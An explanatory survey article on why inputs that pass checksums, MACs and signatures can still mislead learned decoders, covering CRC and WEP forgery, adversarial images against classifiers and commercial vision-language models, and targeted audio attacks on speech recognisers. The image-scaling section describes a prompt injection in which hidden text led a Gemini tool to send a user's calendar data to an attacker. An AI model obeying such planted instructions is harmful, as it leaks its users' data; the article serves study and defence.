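# Semantic versus bit-level robustness: how inputs that pass integrity checks can mislead learned decoders

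## What integrity checks test and what a learned decoder adds

Bit-level robustness is the ability of a storage or communication system to deliver the same bits that went in, or to raise an error when it cannot. Semantic robustness is the ability to deliver the same meaning. Engineers have worked on bit-level robustness since the 1940s and have excellent tools for it, such as checksums, hashes, authentication codes, digital signatures and error-correcting codes. Semantic robustness became a separate engineering problem much later, when neural networks began to do the decoding. A network that turns bits into a picture, a sentence or a label can get the content wrong even when every bit is correct, and an attacker can cause this deliberately.

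In *Semantic Communications*, a review of the field, Maric (2026) notes that Shannon's mathematical theory of communication generally leaves the meaning of a message outside the problem. This caused few problems for a long time. An image format such as PNG has a published decoding procedure, so any correct program turns the same file into the same pixels, and a person looks at the result. A learned decoder, by contrast, is a trained neural network that turns received bits, tokens or signals into content or a decision. Its behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody specified in advance what it should do with each possible input.

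### From source to interpretation

Suppose a roadside camera photographs a stop sign and sends the picture to a car. An encoder turns the photograph x into a string of bits b. The transmitter sends b across a channel, where noise or an attacker may alter it, and the car receives b′. A decoder turns b′ into an interpretation m′, here the label "stop sign".

x → b → b′ → m′

All the standard integrity checks test the middle arrow, from b to b′. They don't test how x became b or how b′ becomes m′.

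A learned decoder's interpretation m′ depends on more than the received bits b′. It can be written as m′ = f(b′; θ, k), where θ is the network's weights and k is the context the sender and receiver share, such as a codebook, a knowledge base or the conversation so far. If θ or k changes, the same bits can yield a different interpretation.

The function f may also react violently to small changes in its input. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, give the usual way of measuring this:

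worst-case loss = sup over δ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

Here y is the correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong, and S(x) is the set of alterations δ that the attacker may make to x. The limit on their size is called the perturbation budget. "Sup" means the largest value the penalty can reach within that set. An error rate under random noise is an average, so a decoder may have a low one and still do very badly in the worst case, because random noise rarely produces the δ that an attacker would search for. The worst-case penalty is meaningful only for a stated S(x), since a network that withstands one kind of alteration may fail under another.

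### What a pass proves

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a short remainder that the sender appends to a message. To compute it, the sender adds zeros to the end of the message and divides by the generator, a fixed bit pattern that sender and receiver have agreed on. The remainder then replaces the zeros. The division uses XOR, which is addition without carrying (1 + 1 = 0). The receiver divides the message and appended remainder by the same generator and accepts them if the result has no remainder.

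For the message 1101 and the generator 1011, the division runs like this:

```
1101000    message with three zeros added
1011000    generator under the leading 1
0110000
0101100
0011100
0010110
0001010
0001011
0000001    remainder 001
```

The sender therefore transmits 1101001. If noise flips any single bit on the way, the receiver's division leaves a remainder and the word fails. But the generator itself, written as the seven-bit word 0001011, also divides without remainder. Add it to the transmitted word:

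1101001 + 0001011 = 1100010

This new word passes too. The receiver accepts 1100 in place of 1101, and thirteen has become twelve.

The trick works because the check is linear. The remainder of a sum is the sum of the remainders, so adding two words with zero remainder gives another word with zero remainder. Of the 127 ways to alter a seven-bit word, fifteen pass this check. Random noise produces one of these only by chance, but an attacker can choose one deliberately. A 32-bit CRC lets through only about one random pattern in four billion, but it doesn't make choosing one any harder. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that the data wasn't corrupted by accident, but it provides no evidence against deliberate changes.

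The designers of WEP, the original security protocol for Wi-Fi, relied on a CRC for intent as well. WEP computed a 32-bit CRC, c(M), of each message M, joined the two, and encrypted the result by XORing it with a keystream, a long run of pseudorandom bits that depends on a secret key. One might expect the encryption to protect the checksum. In 2001 Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, showed that it does not. Let K be the keystream and C the encrypted packet, and let Δ be any change the attacker wants to make. The attacker adds Δ and its own CRC to the packet:

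C + (Δ, c(Δ)) = K + (M, c(M)) + (Δ, c(Δ)) = K + (M + Δ, c(M + Δ))

The right-hand side is a correct encryption of the altered message with a correct checksum. The attacker needs only the difference between the old text and the new one, not the key or the message itself. Borisov and colleagues describe how an attacker can use this to change a packet's destination address, so that the access point decrypts the packet and forwards it to the attacker. Real 802.11 Security's *Appendix B. Example Message Modification* works through the bit-flipping attack by hand on the single letter N.

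WEP's checksum also used no key. Anyone who learned the plaintext of one packet could recover that packet's keystream, write a new message, compute its CRC and encrypt both with that keystream. An attacker could easily obtain a known plaintext by sending the victim an e-mail and waiting for it to cross the wireless link. Borisov and colleagues point out that this attack does not depend on the CRC's linearity, so replacing the CRC with any other unkeyed function would not have stopped it.

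A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. A good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest, so an attacker has no known pattern like 0001011 to add that would leave the digest unchanged. If the receiver got the digest from a place the attacker cannot write to, a match proves that the file is the one the digest was computed from, even if the attacker tried to change it. A match proves very little if the digest travels with the file, because the attacker can alter the file and compute a new digest.

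A message authentication code (MAC) supplies the missing key. Sender and receiver share a secret, and the sender computes a tag from the secret and the message together. In the widely used HMAC construction the tag is

T = H((K₀ + opad) ‖ H((K₀ + ipad) ‖ M))

where H is a hash function, K₀ is the secret key brought to a standard length, opad and ipad are fixed constants, + is XOR again, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe what a valid tag establishes: somebody who knows the key made it, and made it for this message. That holds against any attacker without the key. It does not convince an outsider, because the receiver holds the same key and could have made the tag too. Nor does a tag prove that a message is new. An old message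 with its old tag will pass again unless the protocol numbers its messages or does something equivalent.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Because the verifier cannot produce signatures, a signature also serves as evidence to a third party, a property that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) calls non-repudiation.

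All of this assumes that the mathematics holds, and two disclosures in 2026 showed that it may not. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. In December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether they include any signature schemes, but they did rule out NIST's post-quantum standards, which include two signature schemes approved in August 2024. Such weaknesses affect whether passing an integrity check proves that the bits are correct, not whether correct bits carry the intended meaning.

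An error-correcting code is designed to repair damage. The sender adds structured redundancy, and the receiver replaces whatever arrives with the nearest valid word. The CRC in the earlier example can also be used this way. Each single-bit error in a seven-bit word leaves a different remainder, so the receiver can look up which bit flipped and flip it back. But suppose the last two bits of 1101001 flip. The receiver gets 1101010, finds the remainder 011, treats it as an error in the fourth bit, and "repairs" the word to 1100010. This is the same forged word as before, except that the receiver made one of the three changes itself. Practical codes, such as the low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in modern Wi-Fi, can repair far more damage, but every code has a limit. Successful decoding shows only that the receiver found a valid word close to what arrived. That word is guaranteed to be the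 right one only if the errors stayed within the limit, and an attacker may be able to push the signal past it. This is one reason designers often put a CRC or a MAC inside the error-correcting code.

### Two conditions that come apart

Bit-level integrity means that the received bits equal the sent bits (b′ = b), while semantic integrity means that the interpreted meaning equals what the source meant (m′ = m). Either condition can hold without the other.

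| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bits equal | The photograph of the stop sign arrives intact and the car's classifier labels it "stop sign". | Someone alters the photograph before the camera sends it. The file arrives intact and the classifier labels it "speed limit". |
| Bits differ | Noise flips the lowest bit of one pixel in an uncompressed photograph. The label stays the same. | 1101 becomes 1100, and an order for thirteen units becomes an order for twelve. |

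Passing an integrity check does not guarantee that b′ = b. The forged CRC word passes although its bits differ, a problem that better cryptography solves. Even when b′ = b, however, m′ may differ from m, and no cryptography on the bits can prevent that. For example, a signature on the altered photograph in the table proves only that the camera signed the altered photograph.

The lower left cell is the basis for research on semantic communication, which is transmission designed to preserve task-relevant meaning rather than every bit. If the only relevant information is that there is a stop sign ahead, the camera can send the car far less than the full picture, and much of what it does send can arrive damaged. Integrity checks are too strict for such a system because a single flipped bit causes a MAC check to fail even when it makes no difference to the task.

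*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of semantic noise: ambiguity in the text, transmission errors, detail lost in compression, and deliberate attack. Bit-level tools deal with transmission errors and attacks that change bits in transit. Ambiguity and compression loss arise before the sender computes a checksum, so the checksum doesn't detect them.

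Zhang and colleagues survey only failures that persist while encryption, authentication and error correction all work correctly, which belong in the upper right cell. They collect other researchers' attacks and run none of their own, so the survey is good evidence that many such failures exist but poor evidence of how often an attacker could succeed against a particular system, or what resources that would take. That evidence has to come from the individual experiments.

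### Where interference enters

An attacker may alter a photograph before the sender encodes it. The best-known method uses the classifier's gradients to find the tiny pixel changes that most increase its error, then applies them to the photograph. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model misreads it. The sender then compresses, checksums and signs the altered picture as usual. Zhang and colleagues write that such attacks often "bypass integrity checks", which is slightly misleading because the check still runs and correctly passes bits that arrived as sent. A longer CRC or a stronger signature would not detect the change unless a trusted party had signed the picture before the attacker altered it.

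If an attacker swaps a few bits in transit, or a few of the tokens a learned encoder uses to describe an image, the received bits b′ differ from the sent bits b, and a MAC over those bits exposes the swap. A CRC does not, because the attacker can adjust it to match the altered bits, as was possible in WEP. If an experiment swaps tokens on a link with no MAC and the receiver's picture changes, the result measures how sensitive the decoder is but does not show that authentication fails.

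Some systems send an analogue signal that carries no checkable bits. In deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), one trained network maps an image directly to radio symbols and another maps the received symbols back to an image. The symbols take continuous values and always arrive a little changed, so there are no sent bits b to match against received bits b′, and a CRC has nothing to cover. An attacker can add a radio signal shaped to mislead the decoder. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic jamming, and write that it can leave bit error rates and CRC checks largely unaffected. That can only be true of systems that still carry bits somewhere, because a pure DeepJSCC link has no bit error rate or CRC. When a conventional link breaks down, the operator can see packets go missing and error counters rise. A DeepJSCC decoder outputs an image whatever it receives, so the operator gets no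 such sign of failure.

The last way to mislead the decoder is through the receiver's model or the shared context, θ and k in the formula above. Meng and colleagues describe attackers who deploy their own pre-trained parameters on a user's device to steer its results, and others who insert harmful data into a knowledge base. The message itself can be intact in both cases. Bit-level protection helps with only some of these problems, and the surveys could be clearer about which. A signature on the model file stops an outsider from substituting a forged one, but it does not help against poisoned training data, since the legitimate developer will sign the poisoned model in good faith. Bit-level checks are also only sometimes useful when the shared context has drifted apart, so that the two ends read identical transmissions differently. Comparing hashes reveals the drift with very little computation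 if the two copies are supposed to be identical, but it is useless if each end keeps adapting by design, because the hashes will differ all the time.

An attack can succeed because a check passed or because there was no check, and it is not always clear from published results which happened. If the system carries bits but has no check, the designer can add one, which may stop the attack. Adding another check of the same kind does not help when the existing one passed correctly, so the defence has to come from the model or from control over the source. DeepJSCC is harder to protect with a MAC, because the designer must first add bits, which introduces the redundancy and sudden breakdowns that the design was meant to avoid.

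### Measuring distortion and meaning

To claim that meaning changed, a study needs some way to measure it. Many begin with plain distortion, which is easy to compute. The mean squared error (MSE) between an original with values x₁ … xₙ and a reconstruction with values x′₁ … x′ₙ is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is better:

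PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 for ordinary 8-bit images. An average error of about eight grey levels gives roughly 30 decibels.

Neither MSE nor PSNR accounts for what an image shows. For example, a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels might contain a small 3. Brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, though anyone would still read a 3. Changing just three pixels by 100 levels each is enough to close the open side of the digit and make it an 8. This gives an MSE of 29.3 and a PSNR of 33.5 decibels, so both measures rate the image with the wrong digit as the better copy.

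One of the three main ways studies measure meaning is to run a task classifier on the output and count how often its label is right. This is objective and easy to run, and for a car approaching a junction, the right label may be exactly what matters. But Maric notes that the score covers only the chosen task and dataset. A picture can also keep its label while losing everything else of interest. The classifier is itself a learned decoder, so when its label changes, the transmitted picture may be badly damaged, or the picture may be fine and the classifier fragile.

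Embedding similarity is more general. A network turns each text or image into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that items with related content get similar lists, and the study reports how closely the two lists point in the same direction. However, related items can differ in meaning. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" share their topic and nearly all their words, so they may well score as close. Maric warns that a high score does not guarantee that a negation, a number or a location has survived. These are the details an attacker would want to change. Proposals for semantic signatures, which authenticate a representation of the content instead of the exact bits, face the same problem, because such a signature accepts any two messages that its representation does not distinguish.

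Human judgement is another check, and people catch errors such as a missing "not". But they are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and their answers depend on the question and on how long they have to look. Much of the work on adversarial examples also uses the human reading as the reference. A picture counts as unchanged because a person still sees a stop sign in it, and the classifier counts as wrong because it disagrees. This is reasonable for road signs but harder to defend for material that people themselves interpret poorly, such as a medical scan or a noisy recording. In those cases, Maric's advice that a study should state whose interpretation it measures is worth following.

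## Photographs altered before the file is saved

An attacker who alters a photograph before anyone saves it changes x itself, so every later step can run without a single wrong bit.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce it:

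minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that, for every image tested, a change that was hard to see could make a classifier mislabel it. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though the average distortion was under two grey levels out of 255.

They also used handwritten digits to compare random changes with changes chosen to cause errors. With random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly. Chosen changes about a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Many of the altered digits also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different examples. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks, but this transfer meant that an attacker might not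 need access to the target network.

### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed this vulnerability to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Changing the image by δ therefore changes the score by

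w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose a model's score is linear in the pixel values, with weights w, and an attacker may change each of the n pixel values by at most ε. A change δ shifts the score by the sum of the terms wᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the attacker's best choice is δ = ε · sign(w). If the weights have average magnitude m, this shifts the score by εmn. With ε and m fixed, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

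A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image its training loss J is approximately so:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The same argument now gives the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Training software already computes gradients, so the attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. It is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

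A common input size for a classifier is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. In this example, every weight has size 0.001, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each value by 8/255, or eight grey levels.

aligned signs: 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

random signs: √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

Random signs mostly cancel, so the size of their sum typically grows with the square root of n. The aligned change shifts the score 388 times as much as a typical random change, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a stop sign, a drop of 4.7 takes the classifier from 91% confident to 9%, while a drop of 0.012 leaves it at 91%. Random noise would have to change each pixel value by about 3,100 grey levels to typically shift the score by 4.7, but an 8-bit image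 has only 256 levels.

A test with random noise is therefore almost useless as evidence about chosen noise. Training on random noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on randomly perturbed images and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Their error rates were 86% and 90%, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

The linear approximation holds only near the original image. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, the method caused error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for every budget from 2 to 32 grey levels. Sixteen times the budget bought the attacker at most six points, presumably because one long step overshoots. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient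 after each:

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

The step size is α, and P moves any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses steps of 2/255 and limits the total change to each pixel value to 8/255, a standard setting for small images.

### Training on attacked images

The main general defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. In the notation of the worst-case loss, the aim is

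min over θ of E[ max over δ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with putting the defence in this form, with PGD as the attack. It is expensive. With ten attack steps per training step, the developer computes about eleven times as many gradients as usual.

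Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier with the one-step attack, which needs less computation, and its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested it against the same kind of attack, however, and a defence tuned to one attack may fail against a better one. *Auto-ART* recounts that Croce and Hein later retested more than fifty defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and found that the reported robustness of most was more than ten percentage points too high.

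AutoAttack scores are now the usual measure of robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected them for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the best model classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, the best model classifies 62.12% correctly at 4/255. The same ImageNet model gets 78.80% right on clean images, so an attacker limited to four grey levels can make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier scores 91.0% on clean images. Some of this gap comes from architecture, but Bunzel finds that robust ImageNet models trail ordinary models of the same architecture by 8.5 points on average.

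A robust classifier does not necessarily sort pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. That gap is still sizeable, but the pictures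 were designed to be contentious.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It usually begins with a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into features for the language model. Attackers can target the encoder much as they would a classifier. Because many encoders learn similar features, an attack on one often works on models whose internals the attacker has never seen, which is called a black-box attack.

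In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) start with a source picture and a target picture of something else. They adjust the source, by at most 16/255 per pixel value, until five openly available models assign it features close to the target's. Then they ask a commercial model to describe the altered picture. They count the attack as successful if a language model rates the similarity between this description and the commercial model's description of the target at 0.5 or higher.

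Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, the attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average against six commercial models, while an earlier method with the same budget succeeded 34.8% of the time. In August 2026 the team tested five newer models, and the attack's success rate averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The three GPT-5.6 models resisted the attack more often than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had, but Gemini-3.7-Flash resisted it slightly less often than Gemini-3.5-Flash, so newer models are not uniformly safer.

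Sixteen grey levels is a large change to allow. If every pixel value moved by that much, the peak signal-to-noise ratio would be 24 decibels, and an attentive viewer might notice a faint texture in a clear sky. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes attacks that kept the ratio above 30 decibels. Their highest success rate against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still 97%, and it was 93% for a version that sent the target no queries while building the attack.

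Adversarial training helps here too. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an open model, fails almost completely under perturbations of 8/255 with its ordinary encoder but keeps part of its performance with an adversarially trained one. Developers of open models can swap the encoder and measure the result, but users of a commercial model can't change its encoder.

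### What the file's checks cover

A PNG file consists of chunks, each ending with a 32-bit CRC. The program that saves the picture computes the CRCs after the alteration, so they are correct for the perturbed picture, as is any hash or signature computed later. Someone who receives a stranger's photograph seldom has a trusted hash of the original to compare it with. Stronger bit-level protection can even help the attacker, because an error-correcting code also repairs damage to the perturbation.

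The perturbation is at more risk from ordinary image processing. When a program saves an 8-bit image it rounds each value to a whole grey level, so a change of less than half a level to an 8-bit original disappears. Attackers avoid this by using whole levels. JPEG compression is harder to plan for, since it discards fine detail and much of a typical perturbation is fine detail. Jia and colleagues measured how often their attack survived several kinds of processing, using 100 pairs of pictures on which it did better than on the full thousand:

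| Processing before the model sees the picture | Mean success against six commercial models |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Colour depth cut from 8 bits to 4 | 77.8% |
| Median filter over 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purifier | 58.7% |

Four bits leave sixteen levels per colour, about seventeen grey levels apart, so no change within the attacker's budget spans a whole step. The attack probably still works because some pixel values lie close enough to a rounding boundary to be pushed across it, and over many thousands of values these shifts roughly reproduce the pattern. Filtering is more effective, but the attack still succeeds more than half the time. These figures may overstate how well the defences work, because an attacker who knew which filter was in use could include it in the optimisation.

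### Pictures that change when they shrink

Resizing can destroy a perturbation, but an attacker can also exploit it. Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, demonstrated pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once the product has shrunk them. The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and several other products. Researchers had already used image-scaling attacks against older vision systems with fixed input sizes, as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes.

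This works through aliasing, the effect that also makes wheels appear to turn backwards on film. To shrink a picture, a program computes each new pixel from a few of the old ones, weighting some much more heavily than others. The small picture is therefore a sample of the large one, and if the large one varies quickly from pixel to pixel, the sample can show a pattern that people don't see at full size.

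In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded such a picture to the Gemini tool, and the hidden text led the model to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's e-mail address. The attack also required a configuration that let the model use outside tools without asking the user.

Later work tried to make the method more reliable. *Chameleon* (2025) adjusts the picture repeatedly in response to the model's output, and reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for fixed pictures. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the model must miss the hidden content when the picture is 512 pixels across and describe it when the picture is 64 pixels across. The test compares only the model's own answers, and the paper does not claim that a person would miss the content at full size.

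Unlike adversarial examples, these attacks don't depend on a mistake by the decoder. The user and the model are given different pictures, and a person looking at the shrunken one would read the same words as the model. Hashing the uploaded file doesn't help, because the receiver's own software shrinks the picture after the check has passed. Adversarial training doesn't address the problem either. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, showing the user exactly what the model will receive. It also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action.

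### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about the cause. The linear explanation is the oldest of the main candidates, and the success of the fast gradient sign method supports it. Many networks are made up of flat pieces joined at creases, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two lie on different pieces, with more creases in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This refutes the literal version of the explanation, but the pieces may still slope in similar directions. If so, many small aligned changes would add up much as they do in the worked example.

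*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) offers a geometric explanation instead. The boundary between two classes may be tilted so that it lies very close to the real images, and a small change in a direction where real images hardly vary is then enough to cross it. Other geometric explanations rely on general properties of high-dimensional spaces.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifier is responding to faint patterns in photographs that do predict the label, though people don't use them. A classifier trained only for accuracy will learn any pattern that helps. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and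 to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the new labels in ordinary photographs.

This is the best evidence for any of the accounts, because the researchers altered real photographs and confirmed a prediction that few people would have expected to hold. It doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite a construction by Nakkiran that does not use such patterns.

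More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition could explain adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Normally few features are active at once and they interfere only slightly, but an attacker can weakly activate many overlapping features to produce a large false signal. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could show only that adversarial training reduced superposition, which they measured indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

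*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the last two accounts: adversarial training makes a network drop the fragile patterns, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. This would also explain why robust classifiers are less accurate on clean images, since the patterns they drop were useful.

### Are tiny changes a realistic threat?

A common objection is that real attackers have no reason to keep each pixel's change within eight grey levels. They can rotate a picture, crop it, change its colours or use a different one. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifts of hue and saturation alone cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Such shifts can far exceed the usual limit and still leave the object easy to recognise.

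A small budget makes the experiment easy to interpret. If the change is too slight to alter what the picture shows, the correct label stays the same and any new answer is an error. With larger changes, somebody has to check whether each picture's label is still correct. Even the standard budget doesn't fully avoid this problem. The same work reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. A small budget also suits some real attackers, such as someone who needs a picture to get past a human moderator and then mislead a model.

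Tests limited to small pixel changes are more useful for evaluating attacks than defences. If changing pixels by up to eight grey levels fools a classifier, an attacker allowed larger changes can fool it too, so a successful attack is informative whatever real attackers prefer. But a successful defence has only been shown to work against the changes it was tested on. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, handled naturally occurring variation in images worse than ordinary versions in most cases.

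## Recordings altered to change the transcript

A digital recording is also a list of numbers, usually 16,000 for each second of speech, and an attacker can change them slightly before anyone saves the file. The decoder is a speech recogniser, which turns the recording into text. Unlike an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a recogniser can output almost any sentence, so an attacker can try to choose what the speaker appears to have said.

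### Choosing the transcript

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. Their attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed to make DeepSpeech output a sentence they had chosen. They thought an untargeted attack, which only has to cause errors, was of little use to an attacker, who gains nothing if "test sentence" becomes "test sentense".

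DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame it gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a special blank symbol. To read off the text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Several sequences can therefore produce the same word. With three frames, and a dash for the blank, five sequences produce "no": nno, noo, –no, n–o and no–. Each is called an alignment. The probability of an alignment is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of the word is the sum over all its alignments. Suppose the network gives these values:

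```
           n     o     blank
frame 1   0.6   0.1   0.3
frame 2   0.3   0.3   0.4
frame 3   0.1   0.6   0.3
```

Pr("no") = 0.108 + 0.108 + 0.054 + 0.144 + 0.054 = 0.468

The loss is −log Pr, here about 0.76. Developers train recognisers with this loss because their transcripts don't record when the speaker said each letter. It also suits an attacker, who can use gradient descent to raise the total probability of the chosen sentence without deciding in advance where each letter should fall.

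Carlini and Wagner measured the size of the change δ in decibels, relative to the original recording x:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

At −20 decibels, the largest change is a tenth of the largest value in the recording. For a target sentence t, the attack then solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where c sets how much weight the target sentence gets. Each time the attack finds a solution, it lowers the limit τ and continues until it can find no more.

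"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested an attack on DeepSpeech using 100 recordings, with ten wrong sentences chosen for each. DeepSpeech output exactly the chosen sentence in every case. The distortion averaged −31 decibels, meaning the largest change was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's peak, though some recordings needed much more. The attack also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as chosen sentences, with an average distortion of −20 decibels. Making it transcribe speech as silence was easier and required less than −45 decibels of distortion. This may partly explain why long recordings were easier to attack than short ones, since the attacker can silence unwanted sounds instead of creating new ones.

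### Hiding the change from the ear

A limit in decibels applies equally at every moment and pitch, but how audible a sound is depends on the sounds around it. A faint hiss that is obvious in a pause may be inaudible under a loud vowel, because loud sounds hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used the model of hearing behind MP3 compression to exploit masking in attacks on recognisers that combined a neural network with older statistical methods.

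Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied masking to Lingvo, a fully neural recogniser. They split each recording into short overlapping windows and estimated a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k in each window. Their attack minimises

loss(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

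where p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k. Any part of the perturbation below the threshold adds nothing to the second term, however large it is in absolute terms. Optimising both terms from the start proved difficult. Qin and colleagues therefore began with an ordinary attack under an amplitude limit, then removed that limit and pushed the perturbation below the threshold. They raised α while the attack kept working and lowered it when the attack failed.

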